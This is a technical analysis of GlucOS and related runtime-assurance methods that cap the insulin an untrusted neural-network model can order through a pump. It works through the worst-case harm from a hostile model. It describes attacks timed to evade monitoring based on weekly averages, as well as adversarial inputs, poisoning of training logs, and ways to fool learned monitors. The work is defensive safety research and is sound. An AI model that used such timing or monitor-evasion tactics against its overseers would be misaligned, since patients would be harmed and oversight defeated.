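The worst case in this subsection is calculated from the rule used by Venugopalan and colleagues, who do not derive one themselves. The figures come from that calculation, not from their tests.

In any three hours, the third-party model can add at most three hours' worth of basal insulin to what the safe model orders. Over a day, the extra insulin averages no more than the basal rate. If the model adds this much without cause, as a hostile model might all night, the safe model will detect surplus insulin and low glucose and cut its own rate to zero. The pump then delivers only the extra insulin, which averages no more than the basal insulin the patient needs anyway.

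Both halves of this argument are necessary. If the safe model did not cut its rate, the patient would receive up to two units per hour while needing one, and the surplus would lower glucose by 50 mg/dL every hour. The argument also assumes that the basal setting matches the patient's need, but the body may need far less during exercise, so even the basal rate can be too much.

A hostile model can still control when the insulin is delivered. Three units given at once would lower glucose by a total of 150 mg/dL, which from a starting level of 110 gives a calculated value below zero. Glucose does not fall that far because the BioKernel withholds the basal flow while the liver keeps releasing glucose. Withholding the basal flow takes hours to have its full effect, because basal insulin from earlier in the evening is still acting. The table applies a typical insulin curve, which peaks at 75 minutes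 and lasts six hours, to this dose.

| Hours after the dose | Fall caused by the three units (mg/dL) | Rise from withholding basal insulin (mg/dL) | Resulting glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| 1 | 33 | 4 | 81 |
| 2 | 83 | 24 | 51 |
| 3 | 119 | 58 | 49 |
| 4 | 139 | 101 | 72 |
| 5 | 148 | 149 | 111 |

Glucose reaches its lowest point, about 46 mg/dL, two and a half hours after the dose. Clinicians class anything below 54 as level 2 hypoglycaemia, the more serious kind. The person would probably recover if they ate sugar, but they might be asleep. The calculation leaves out the hormones that counter low glucose, as well as exercise and alcohol, which could make the fall worse.

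The pump's maximum rate, four times the basal rate, makes this attack considerably weaker. The pump cannot deliver three units at once, and the limit slows delivery further as the allowance runs down. If a model requests the maximum from the start, the pump delivers about 1.8 units above the baseline in the first half hour and 2.6 by the end of the first hour. Part of this insulin replaces what the patient would have received anyway, because the safe model stops the basal flow within minutes. On the same insulin curve, glucose falls by a little under 50 mg/dL, to the low 60s, which is still hypoglycaemia, but of the milder kind.

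An attacker could do more harm by waiting for a worse moment, such as when glucose is steady at 90 mg/dL. The same requests would then take it to the low 50s. The BioKernel's shut-off threshold, which King set at 80, would help little here because glucose would take about an hour to reach it, and by then the pump would have delivered most of the allowance.

The threshold is more useful against repeated doses. The dose limit counts only insulin delivered in the last three hours, but insulin acts for up to six. Three hours after the large single dose in the table, the limit no longer counts that dose, although a fifth of it has yet to act and glucose is at 49 mg/dL. If the dose limit were the only check, the model could then deliver another three units. If it did so every three hours, glucose would stay between roughly 30 and 45 mg/dL, even though the total insulin never exceeded the basal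 need. The shut-off prevents this by blocking insulin until glucose is back above the threshold.

### The limit on withholding insulin

GlucOS also has a lower bound, which stops the model from withholding too much insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues do not give its size. If it mirrors the upper bound, the model can deliver up to three units less than the baseline over any three-hour period.

The safe model prevents a hostile model from cutting off the patient's insulin entirely, even though withholding one unit per hour is enough to cancel the basal flow. As glucose rises, the safe model increases its dose, and the patient receives everything beyond the permitted shortfall. With the simple proportional controller described above, a model that withheld as much as possible at every cycle would leave glucose about 20 mg/dL above the target, and an integral term would reduce that excess. A model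 would do more harm by saving its shortfall for the start of a large meal, when the patient most needs insulin. This could cause several hours of high glucose before the safe model corrected it.

The lower bound also catches the model that holds glucose at 160. At each cycle, the safe model calculates that one unit is missing and sets a rate of three units per hour, while the predictive model requests one unit per hour. The shortfall grows by two units per hour. After about an hour, it is large enough for the BioKernel to start raising the pump rate above the request, which brings glucose down. Because the safe model responds to the actual glucose level, the running comparison reveals a problem that comparing daily totals would miss.

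This way of counting may also create a weakness. The safe model's output includes the same missing unit every five minutes until it is delivered. After an hour at 160, the sum therefore shows a shortfall of two units, although one unit would bring glucose back to 110. If the BioKernel credits the whole shortfall towards the upper bound, as the published steps imply, the model can now deliver five units above the baseline. Only one of these is needed, which leaves a surplus of four units when the bound was meant to allow three. A hostile model could therefore deliver a larger overdose by first withholding insulin.

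The BioKernel could prevent this by ignoring past shortfalls when it calculates how much extra insulin to allow. But a good model that dosed early and then held back would have to wait the full three hours to recover its allowance. A designer would probably accept this drawback because too much insulin is the more immediate danger.

### Small automatic boluses

The dose limit described so far applies to temporary rates, but GlucOS can also give small automatic boluses, called micro-boluses, which the pump delivers immediately. Venugopalan and colleagues list separate checks for them:

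- At least 4.2 minutes have passed since the last micro-bolus.
- Glucose is at least 20 mg/dL above the target.
- Predicted glucose is no more than 2 mg/dL below the current reading.
- The amount is within an allowed range.

They do not state whether a micro-bolus also has to pass the dose limit, or whether it counts towards the three-hour sum. This greatly affects how much insulin a hostile model could deliver while glucose is high. A gap of 4.2 minutes permits one micro-bolus per cycle, or twelve an hour. If each could be as large as a quarter of a unit, a model that controlled them could add three units per hour, and a cap on the pump's hourly rate would not restrict these doses.

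The glucose checks offer limited protection against this because insulin acts slowly. At a reading of 210, the model could request a micro-bolus at every cycle for most of an hour before the readings fell enough to block the next one. The reactive safe model would count the boluses as insulin on board and stop the basal flow, but it could not remove insulin the pump had already delivered.

GlucOS may already avoid the problem by calculating each micro-bolus from the rate allowed under the dose limit. In that case, the bolus only delivers permitted insulin sooner. If the amount is based on the predictive model's request instead, the BioKernel should add the proposed bolus to the three-hour sum before approving it, and refuse any insulin over the limit. Even then, boluses would let a model deliver its permitted insulin faster than the pump's maximum rate allows, though only while glucose is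 at least 20 mg/dL above the target.

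## What the dose limit stops and what it costs

Researchers have tested the dose limit against hostile models only in simulation, since running one on a person would be unethical. Venugopalan and colleagues gave simulated patients a good predictive model and two sabotaged versions of it, with and without the limit. Without the limit, a model that overdosed tenfold would have killed the patients. With the limit, patients on that model spent about an hour a day less in range than on the reactive safe model alone. The good model, under the same limit, kept them in range about an hour a day longer than the safe model alone.

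### The simulated patients

The tests ran on simglucose, an open-source program that calculates how a virtual patient's glucose responds to food and insulin. It reimplements a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers. Each virtual patient is a set of values for equations that describe how food leaves the gut, how injected insulin reaches the blood and how the body responds to it. At every step, the controller receives a simulated sensor reading and returns a pump rate, which the program uses to calculate the next reading. Venugopalan and colleagues used 21 of the program's 30 patients (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children) and do not explain how they chose them.

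Their good model was a neural network based on *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, by Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023). They tested it on scenarios it had not trained on, but they do not say whether it had trained on the same patients. If so, it had an advantage it would not have with a new patient. The overdosing version delivered ten times the insulin the network calculated, and the underdosing version delivered a tenth.

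| What sets the dose | Average time in range | Hours per day in range |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive safe model alone | 82.48% | 19.8 |
| Good model, no limit | 88.44% | 21.2 |
| Good model, limited | 86.84% | 20.8 |
| Tenfold overdose, no limit | 0% | 0 |
| Tenfold overdose, limited | 78.22% | 18.8 |

Without the limit, the overdose kept glucose below 70 mg/dL for 100 per cent of the time. That figure presumably leaves out the start of each run, because even a tenfold dose takes time to act. For the underdosing model, Venugopalan and colleagues describe three patients and give no exact average. These three spent most of their time above 180 mg/dL without the limit, but all were in range more than 70 per cent of the time with it.

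The safe model alone is the most useful baseline, because a patient can use it without trusting any outside supplier. Compared with it, a good model under the limit gains 4.4 percentage points and the overdosing model loses 4.3. The limit reduces the good model's gain by 1.6 points, or 23 minutes a day, leaving almost three-quarters of it.

If time in range were all that mattered, trying an unknown model would be worthwhile even if the chance that it was hostile were close to one in two. But time in range counts high and low glucose equally. The good model caused no hypoglycaemia when it ran without the limit, so its patients were out of range only when their glucose was too high. An overdose pushes glucose too low, which is more immediately dangerous.

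### Low glucose under attack

In the 2024 version of their preprint, Venugopalan and colleagues set a security goal of keeping time in hypoglycaemia below 4 per cent, the American Diabetes Association's recommended maximum. The October 2025 revision replaces this with the goal to "reduce or eliminate hypoglycemia". Both versions report time in hypoglycaemia when the model overdoses without the limit, but neither reports it for the same attack with the limit on.

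The published averages suggest that the system missed the goal of keeping low glucose under 4 per cent of the time. Under the limited attack, patients were out of range 21.8 per cent of the time, so meeting the goal would mean that their glucose was high more than 17.8 per cent of the time. Patients on the safe model alone were out of range only 17.5 per cent of the time, high and low together. Patients under attack would therefore have had to spend more time high than patients on the safe model, even though the attack constantly requested extra insulin. This could happen if the safe model withheld so much insulin after each low that glucose rebounded, but it is unlikely. If all the time out of range was low glucose, patients spent more than five hours a day below 70.

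An average over 21 patients also does not show the worst case. Venugopalan and colleagues plotted three patients chosen at random, and each stayed in range more than 70 per cent of the time. They do not report the lowest glucose any patient reached, or how long anyone spent in level 2 hypoglycaemia (below 54 mg/dL).

The attack was milder than it sounds, because the hostile model multiplied the good network's dose by ten, which left a dose of zero unchanged. If the network stopped dosing when glucose was low, as any sound algorithm would, the hostile version stopped too. A model that requested the maximum dose at every cycle, whatever the readings, would have tested the limit harder. The BioKernel's shut-off threshold should block such requests once glucose is low, but Venugopalan and colleagues do not state whether the simulated system included it.

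The virtual patients were also unusually predictable. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that existing simulators cannot represent changes in physiology, so the simulations left out effects such as those of exercise or fever. The limit depends on the safe model's settings, which therefore stayed as accurate at the end of each simulation as they were at the start.

### Who pays for the limit

The cost of the limit to a good model varied greatly with age.

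| Age group | Safe model alone | Good model, no limit | Good model, limited | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.25% | 93.49% | 92.88% | 88% |
| Adolescents | 81.98% | 85.23% | 82.38% | 12% |
| Children | 77.31% | 86.60% | 85.42% | 87% |

Children benefited most. Even with the limit, the network kept them in range for nearly two hours a day longer than the safe model did. Adolescents gained about six minutes. For them, the limit removed nearly all the benefit of having a predictive model, although Venugopalan and colleagues describe the drop across all age groups as slight, which is true in percentage terms.

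The paper does not explain this. One possibility is that the limit is set in hours of basal insulin, while the insulin a meal needs depends on the meal. At a basal rate of one unit per hour, the three-unit allowance covers most of a dinner that needs four units, but only a third of one that needs nine. If the virtual adolescents needed large meal doses relative to their basal rates, they would reach the limit sooner than the others.

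The result could also come from a single patient. The overall averages are consistent with groups of about seven, and in a group of seven, one patient who lost 20 points would account for the entire drop of 2.85. Results for each patient would show whether this happened.

This result matters because adolescents have the most to gain from automation. In Heath's *With AI, a New “Metabolic Watchdog” Takes Diabetes Care*, an article in a UC Davis engineering magazine, endocrinologist and GlucOS co-author Stephanie Crossen calls adolescence the time of life when diabetes management suffers most. A teenager who forgets to dose for meals needs a model that can act on a forecast, but in this simulation the dose limit left the predictive model almost no better than the reactive one.

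A longer allowance might help them, but Venugopalan and colleagues publish results only for an allowance of three hours of basal insulin. Running the same simulations with allowances of one to six hours would show how much benefit each additional hour adds and how much extra harm it permits. Three hours is a reasonable choice based on physiology, but nobody has shown that it is the best one.

### Bob's week on the neural network

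Bob is the only person who has received insulin under the dose limit. Sam King, who wrote the first BioKernel and is the senior author on the GlucOS paper, told Heath that he is Bob. The safe model controlled his pump from 23 November 2023 until late January 2024. He then tried the network for a few days and used it exclusively from 31 January. Venugopalan and colleagues report results for the first week of exclusive use. His time in range was 97.2 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent without the network, and his time in hypoglycaemia fell from 0.67 per cent to zero.

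These differences are very small. Time in range rose by 13 minutes a day. The hypoglycaemia that disappeared amounted to a little over an hour a week, and one ordinary episode can last that long, so a week without one could easily be due to chance.

The safe model took over on Thanksgiving Day and ran through Christmas and New Year, when people eat large meals at odd hours. The network's week fell in early February. If the earlier figure covers the whole holiday period, the holidays alone could explain an improvement of this size. The order was also not randomized, and Bob knew which model he was using. He could have unintentionally eaten or exercised more carefully because he was watching a new system.

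Venugopalan and colleagues also report that Bob's A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, dropped to 5.8 per cent, close to the range for people without diabetes (5.6 per cent or lower). They credit GlucOS with the drop but do not give the earlier value. The result shows that Bob's diabetes was under excellent control, but a months-long average cannot separate the network's effect from that of the safe model or Bob's own efforts.

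One uncontrolled week can show that the arrangement works in practice. A neural network ran a real pump under the limit through the ordinary disturbances of daily life, with no evident harm to the person using it. The week also shows how often the limit intervened, which none of the paper's simulation results do. The two models issued the same command in 33.0 per cent of cases. The BioKernel used the network's command in 39.9 per cent and the safe model's in 27.1 per cent, so it used the safe model's command in about four in ten disagreements.

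That is equivalent to six and a half hours a day, which is a lot of intervention against a model that nobody suspects of malice. Some of it may be unrelated to the limit, because GlucOS also falls back on the safe model when sensor readings are missing. The split has no category for requests that the BioKernel trimmed, so it probably counts them with the safe model's commands. It also doesn't separate requests for more insulin than the limit allowed from requests for less. Venugopalan and colleagues consider the balance suitable. To know how much the interventions harmed Bob, or which lows they prevented, they would have needed a comparison with the network running unlimited, which would have removed his protection.

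The team took precautions appropriate to an experiment on one person: they reviewed Bob's data with him every week, he saw his endocrinologist quarterly instead of yearly, and they would have stopped if he had spent 8 per cent of any week below 70 or more than 1 per cent below 54. But Bob, the person at risk, was also the work's senior author. The university classed his use as self-evaluation and exempted it from ethics board review. In the public review that accompanies GlucOS in MobiSys' *Accepted Papers* (2026), Matthai Philipose of Microsoft calls this atypical for a safety-critical medical device and writes that it may limit the weight of the clinical findings. He also notes that Bob was highly motivated and technically sophisticated, so his results are weak evidence of how less engaged users would do. The reviewers still praised the realism of the validation, since most research on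 securing these systems is tested only in simulation.

Venugopalan and colleagues do not explain why Bob had replaced the network with rules by July 2025, and they report no glucose results from after the change. The published clinical evidence for a neural network under the dose limit is therefore still limited to one person's first week of use.

### Neural networks in human trials

Other groups have tested neural networks in insulin delivery on more people, though without a limit like the one in GlucOS. The October 2025 revision of the GlucOS preprint still claims that no existing system uses a deep neural network, which is wrong for research systems but may be true of products on sale.

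The network that GlucOS reuses is a counterexample. Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues ran a single-centre crossover trial in adults, with each participant using both treatments. It compared a system that used their meal-detection model against a standard model predictive controller, after meals that participants did not announce. The FDA had approved the trial under its investigational device exemption. Before the trial began, the team checked the meal detector against records of more than 115,000 meals from 150 users of closed-loop systems.

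In a more recent pilot, the network took over the dosing calculation itself. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review of randomized trials, reports that Pryor and colleagues gave six adults a week on AIDANET, a University of Virginia system, and a week on their usual commercial devices. AIDANET's network replaces a model predictive controller and takes up 11 kilobytes, about 1/300 of the space the previous version needed. Average glucose fell from 168 mg/dL on the usual devices to 161 on AIDANET, and time in range rose. With no meal announcements, participants were in range 67.7 per cent of the time and below 70 mg/dL for 1.6 per cent. Simplified meal dosing raised time in range to 70.5 per cent.

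Pryor and colleagues could check their network against a known answer for every set of readings, because it reproduces the decisions of an existing algorithm. GlucOS lacks this check. In 99 per cent of cases, the network's small automatic boluses differed from the original's by less than 0.032 units, which would change glucose by less than 2 mg/dL in the person who eats dinner at seven. When glucose was below 70, the boluses were identical. But a faithful copy cannot forecast any better than the original. A network that has learned to predict dinner from someone's past data has no original to match, so the only way to judge its request in advance is by how much harm it could do. A limit would be useful for a copy too, since the other 1 per cent of commands is about three a day if the system doses every five minutes.

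The virtual patients in the GlucOS simulation spent 82 per cent of their time in range on a simple reactive controller, compared with 68 per cent for the six real adults in the AIDANET study, who used a predictive one. The two groups ate different meals and six adults is a tiny sample, but the gap suggests that virtual patients are considerably easier to treat. Time in range also varied between the six adults by a standard deviation of 9.4 points, more than twice the gain from GlucOS's good model under the limit. Confirming a gain of about four points in people would take a much larger trial than either research team has run.

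*CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (UVA Center for Diabetes Technology, 2026) describes a bigger Virginia trial, which studied 72 people who already used automated insulin delivery over six months. They could try out treatment decisions on a digital twin, a computer model fitted to their own data, while the system adapted its recommendations to them. Their time in range rose from 72 to 77 per cent. The trial did not test neural networks as controllers, but it is a useful comparison because it achieved an improvement about as large as the simulated gain in GlucOS without letting an outside model control the pump. The centre's director, Boris Kovatchev, nonetheless argued in a keynote lecture in March 2026 that diabetes care should move from metabolic models to AI that learns from data. If manufacturers follow that advice, many more dosing decisions will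 come from models that nobody can check against physiology.

### Attacks that the tests left out

Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that subtler attacks are possible but say they focused on extreme ones because these do the most harm. That is true without the dose limit. With the limit in place, the size of an overdose request hardly matters, because the BioKernel cuts a tenfold and a thousandfold overdose to the same rate. The attacker can still choose the timing of requests, but the simulated attack did not exploit this.

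A well-timed attack could have little effect on the weekly average. Suppose a model performs as well as the good network in the simulation, but one night a week, while the person is asleep with glucose steady at 90 mg/dL, it requests the maximum. By the worst-case calculation for the limit, this could take glucose to the low 50s. If glucose stays below 70 for three hours, that is 1.8 per cent of the week. Average time in range falls from 86.8 to about 85 per cent, which is still better than the safe model alone, so a user who judged the model by its weekly average would keep it.

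A hostile model might also withhold insulin first to exploit the possible weakness in how the BioKernel counts past shortfalls. Or it could learn when the person usually exercises and deliver its surplus insulin just beforehand, so that it acts while the body is most sensitive to it.

Simulation could test most of this with little effort. A program could search, for each virtual patient, for the sequence of requests that lowers glucose the most while the limit is in force. The useful results would be the worst-affected patient's lowest glucose and hours spent below 70 and 54 mg/dL. The search would also reveal weaknesses in the limit that nobody had thought of, which testing a fixed tenfold overdose cannot do. Attacks timed for exercise would need a better simulator.

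Neither version of the preprint tests the manipulated meals from the 2024 threat model, and the revision no longer lists them. A handful of sweets, for example, could raise glucose as quickly as the start of a large dinner. A model that recognizes dinners by that early rise would dose for a dinner the person never eats. The limit caps that model's extra insulin, but the safe model also responds to the rise, so the person receives the safe model's correction plus the extra insulin. An ordinary sweet snack could have the same effect without anyone intending harm.

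Researchers have also attacked glucose-forecasting networks directly. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input can cause large errors in the output, as they can in networks that classify images. Changing a few recent readings by no more than normal sensor noise may make a network forecast a rise that will not occur. Other attacks corrupt the training data to teach the network a harmful response to a particular pattern. In GlucOS, a separate app trains new models on the event logs, so anyone who can alter those logs could influence the next model without modifying the current one.

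Under these attacks, a model that was benign and accurate when it passed its tests makes dangerous requests. The dose limit restricts this model exactly as it restricts a malicious one, provided that the safe model still receives correct readings.

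## Other ways to limit an untrusted controller

Before GlucOS, engineers had several ways to limit untrusted controllers in vehicles and aircraft. Most track the state of the machine, such as its speed and position, and intervene while it can still be brought back to safety. The GlucOS dose limit counts insulin instead, so it fails in different situations.

### Switching to a simple controller

In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001, a complex controller that nobody has verified normally runs the machine. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a decision module chooses between them. At every step:

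1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out what state the command would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the module passes the command on.
4. If it could not, the module discards the command and hands control to the simple controller.

The simple controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can still keep the machine safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small rover whose simple controller brakes as hard as it can. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 0.15 metres ahead of a rover moving at that speed, braking will not prevent a collision. The decision module therefore has to switch to the simple controller while the rover still has room to stop.

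In the original design, once the complex controller was switched off, it stayed off until someone turned it back on. On an insulin pump, one bad forecast would leave the patient without the model's help until somebody intervened. Later versions return control automatically, though Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

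Sha's design was mainly a way to use controllers that were too complicated to verify. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) used it to defend against malware, after the Stuxnet worm infected industrial controllers. Stuxnet took motors that normally ran at 807 to 1,210 hertz to 1,410, then 2, then 1,604 hertz, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Mohan and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the complex controller and even its operating system, so they put the simple controller and the decision module on a separate chip that the attacker cannot reach. GlucOS lacks this protection because its trusted part shares a phone, and probably a process, with the model.

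S3A also times the complex controller's code, because malware changes how long the code takes to run. The prototype, which balanced a pendulum, could detect changes as small as 0.6 microseconds. Timing would not help much with a dosing model, because run times on a phone vary far too much and a neural network with malicious weights takes as long to run as one with good weights.

Nesti and colleagues achieve a similar separation on a single chip with a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine runs the neural network under Linux. The other handles the sensors and motors and runs the simple controller and the safety monitor. If the network's output arrives too late, the monitor can switch to the simple controller. They tested this arrangement on a pendulum and a rover. The same arrangement would protect a patient from a dosing model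 that hangs after using up its allowance.

### Why insulin strains the design

Simplex works best when the simple controller can act quickly and forcefully. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a turn in 2016. The aircraft dived at high speed until an automatic system rolled its wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could wait that long because pulling up works within seconds. An insulin pump has no comparable recovery action, because by the time glucose is low, the harmful dose is already in the body.

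The decision module therefore has to judge safety from the insulin on board as well as from glucose. The table shows this for the person who eats dinner at seven, using the same insulin curve as the worst-case calculation for the dose limit. The table assumes that the person starts with steady glucose and does not eat, and that the pump stops right after the surplus dose.

| Glucose at the time of the dose (mg/dL) | Surplus insulin (units) | Lowest glucose afterwards (mg/dL) | Recoverable? |
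|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2 | 79 | Yes |
| 110 | 3 | 46 | No |
| 150 | 3 | 86 | Yes |
| 150 | 4 | 49 | No |

A reading of 150 with four surplus units is more dangerous than a reading of 110 with two, although 150 is further from hypoglycaemia.

Phan and colleagues tested this kind of module on a simulated artificial pancreas. Their simple controller turns the pump off. The module runs a simulation with the pump off and counts a state as recoverable if glucose never falls below 4 millimoles per litre (72 mg/dL). They deliberately undertrained the neural network that controlled the pump so that it would make dangerous requests. Whenever the simple controller took over, the system retrained the network, penalizing requests that would have led to an unrecoverable state.

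In 10,000 simulated runs, the module had to take control in 250 of the first 400 and in none of the rest. Phan and colleagues then ran the original and retrained networks without protection from the same 1,000 starting states. The original made an unrecoverable request in every run, and the retrained network made none.

These results show that retraining can repair a poor network, but they are weaker evidence that patients would be safe. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers know the patient's complete state, including insulin levels that no sensor measures. The module apparently checked requests with the same equations that simulated the patient, so the tests did not cover errors in its model of the body. The recoverable region covers only low glucose, so a network that withheld insulin would never trigger a switch. Retraining is also unlikely to remove a hidden malicious function,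 since it corrects only requests that the network has already made.

Another of their experiments shows a risk of training models on data from a protected system. They trained networks to balance a pendulum behind a filter that replaced unsafe commands with safe ones, and used the safe commands as training examples. When they tested these networks, all 1,000 runs ended in an unsafe command. Networks they had penalized for their own unsafe commands made none. The GlucOS logs record the insulin the pump delivered after the limit was applied, so a model trained on them to dose insulin might never learn which of its requests were dangerous.

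### Checking a recovery plan before each dose

Simplex needs a simple controller that engineers have proved safe in advance, and this proof is difficult for a complicated machine. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) avoids the need for this proof by checking a specific recovery plan at every step. The paper doesn't apply the method to insulin, but it could also work there.

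Suppose the person's glucose is 110 and the predictive model requests two extra units of insulin before dinner. A second untrusted program turns the request into a plan to deliver two units, stop the pump for two hours, and then return to the basal rate. The decision module simulates the plan assuming the person doesn't eat dinner, and finds that glucose would fall no lower than 79. It stores the plan and delivers the two units. Five minutes later, the model requests two more. No plan that starts with this dose keeps glucose above 70, so the module rejects the request and continues the stored plan, which keeps the pump off.

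Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two untrusted programs do, as long as the first stored plan is safe and the module accepts only safe plans. A module could meet this condition by refusing every plan, so they also prove that the model keeps control the whole time if every request leaves a safe plan available and the planner and the module always find it.

A plan has to remain safe indefinitely after its last command. A car's plan can end with the car stopped at the side of the road, but an insulin pump that stays off will eventually kill the patient. An insulin plan therefore has to end at the basal rate, and it is safe only if that rate still matches the patient's needs hours later.

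The module also needs an accurate model of whatever it controls. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, since conventional control theory requires it too. This view is reasonable for their two case studies, groups of robots and F-16s in simulation, but much harder to accept for a person, whose response to insulin can double during a jog.

### Correcting the command

Some methods adjust an unsafe command instead of rejecting it. Hobbs and colleagues describe the aim as finding the safe command closest to the one requested. GlucOS does something similar when it reduces a dose to fit the model's remaining allowance.

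Filters often use a barrier function to decide how much to trim. This function is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter limits how fast its value may shrink, with a tighter limit closer to the edge. For low glucose, the simplest barrier function is the distance above 70 mg/dL. The filter might let glucose fall by no more than this distance per hour. At 170 mg/dL, glucose could then fall by up to 100 mg/dL per hour, but at 90 mg/dL by only 20.

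This simple version would fail for insulin, because a dose hardly changes how fast glucose falls over the next few minutes, so the filter would approve almost any dose. The filter has to apply the rule to the glucose it predicts for the coming hours, so it needs the same information about insulin on board as Simplex does.

Shields work similarly, but software usually generates them from written safety rules, as a list of the actions permitted in each state. Phan and colleagues point out that early shields could handle only a finite number of states and actions. To use one in an insulin pump, a designer would have to divide glucose, insulin on board and dose size into bands.

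Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, tested a barrier function on top of an ordinary PID controller as one baseline for their own method. Over three simulated days with ten unannounced meals, it kept glucose in range 96.9 and 98.5 per cent of the time in two virtual patients, and never let it fall below 70 mg/dL. But the PID controller was benign, so the test does not show how the barrier function would handle a hostile one.

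The Glycemic Safety Tube itself calculates the whole dose, leaving no part of it to an outside model. It is relevant because it has a proof that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The proof holds if the patient's physiology, the rate at which meals add glucose and the errors in estimating the patient's state all stay within known bounds.

Singh and colleagues prove the result by showing that glucose must be moving back towards the middle of the range whenever it reaches an edge. At 180 mg/dL, the active insulin must lower glucose faster than the largest permitted meal raises it. At 70, the controller requests no more insulin, and the body must raise glucose faster than the remaining insulin lowers it. In their average patient, the body raises glucose by about 17 mg/dL per hour. Further conditions require the body to clear insulin quickly enough, since the pump cannot remove it.

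In simulations using the same three equations as the proof, the controller kept glucose in range 100 per cent of the time, including for a patient three times as sensitive to insulin as the average and in 300 runs with randomly varied patients and meals. Singh and colleagues then tested it on a more realistic simulator with 13 state variables. Six virtual patients eating three meals a day were in range 93.4 per cent of the time and above 180 for the rest, so the upper guarantee did not hold in the more complex model. No patient fell below 70, which is encouraging, but six patients are too few to show that the lower guarantee would hold in general.

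Another weakness is that Singh and colleagues set the bounds on estimation errors at three standard deviations and assume that no error exceeds them. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one estimate in 370 falls outside these bounds, which is nearly one a day when the system makes an estimate every five minutes.

*A robust tube-based MPC approach* (2026) describes a model predictive controller that widens the safety margin when the estimate is less certain. In simulation, it caused fewer lows than an ordinary version. A controller like this could replace the reactive safe model in GlucOS. It would give the dose limit a better baseline, but it would not restrict the outside model more tightly.

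### Monitors that learn from data

The methods so far rely on equations that model the body, which fit some patients badly. A monitor can instead learn from data when a dose is dangerous. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) wrote the rules by hand and used an algorithm only to fit the thresholds to each patient. A rule might stop insulin when glucose is below target and falling while insulin on board is above the patient's threshold. A person can still read and check such rules. In simulations with two insulin delivery systems, the monitor prevented 54 per cent of hazards.

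*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) uses machine learning much more. One neural network predicts glucose for the next half hour and another for the next two hours. If either predicts that glucose will leave the range of 70 to 180, a planning algorithm looks for a safe path back to the target. A third network then calculates the insulin needed to follow that path, and its doses replace the controller's.

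Zhou and colleagues tested KnowSafe on 20 virtual patients from two simulators. Each run covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise, like a night after dinner. A fault or attack changed the controller's glucose reading or its insulin rate for part of the run. Of 17,640 runs, 6,545 led to high or low glucose, and they repeated these with different kinds of protection.

| Protection | Hazards prevented |
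|---|---|
| Equations for the body, with fixed rules for the response | 21.1% |
| Fixed rules alone | 50.9% |
| Neural networks trained without safety rules | 52.7% |
| KnowSafe | 92.8% |

With KnowSafe, glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in 44 of the 6,545 runs and never below 54. This strong result does not show that learned monitors are generally better than fixed rules. Zhou and colleagues explain that their rules determined whether to raise or lower insulin but not by how much. A fixed formula can also calculate an amount, as the GlucOS dose limit does.

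The networks also had training data that nobody could safely collect from a real patient, because doing so would require hundreds of overdoses. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate set of networks for each virtual patient on three-quarters of the simulated runs, which included overdoses, and tested it on the rest. The test attacks were therefore of the same kinds as those in training.

The more serious problem with using KnowSafe to limit an untrusted model is that it puts machine learning back inside the trusted computing base. Zhou and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the safety engine and suggest placing it inside the pump as the last step before delivery, where nothing checks its output. If the forecasting networks miss a hazard, the pump delivers the overdose. If the third network miscalculates, the safety engine itself causes the wrong dose. Zhou and colleagues penalized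 the networks during training for breaking the safety rules, which makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

A hostile controller can also influence the monitor, because the forecasting networks take recent insulin commands as input. An attacker with a copy of the networks could search for a series of commands whose effect they predict incorrectly. The short-term network missed no hazards in the tests, but the faults occurred at random times and were not designed to cause wrong forecasts.

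A learned monitor could still be useful outside the trusted computing base. It could warn the user or request less insulin than the predictive model does, and the dose limit would apply to its requests too. The limit would still protect the patient if the monitor missed a hazard, and the limit's lower bound would restrict how much insulin the monitor could withhold in a false alarm.

### Where the GlucOS limit fits

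The methods differ mainly in what they trust and what they promise in return.

| Method | What has to be right | What it then guarantees | What the outside model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Simple controller, decision module, equations for the body | Glucose stays out of the range defined as unsafe | Anything, until a request would leave the recoverable region |
| Black-Box Simplex | Decision module, equations for the body | The same | Anything that leaves a safe recovery plan |
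| Barrier functions and shields | Filter, equations or rules for the body | The same | Anything safe; the filter changes the rest |
| Glycemic Safety Tube | Controller, state estimates, bounds on physiology and meals | Glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL | Nothing |
| KnowSafe | Three neural networks and a planner | Nothing; it prevented 92.8% of simulated hazards | Anything, until the networks predict a hazard |
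| GlucOS dose limit | Reactive safe model, patient settings, dose records | Extra insulin stays within a fixed amount over three hours | Deliver up to three hours of basal insulin early |

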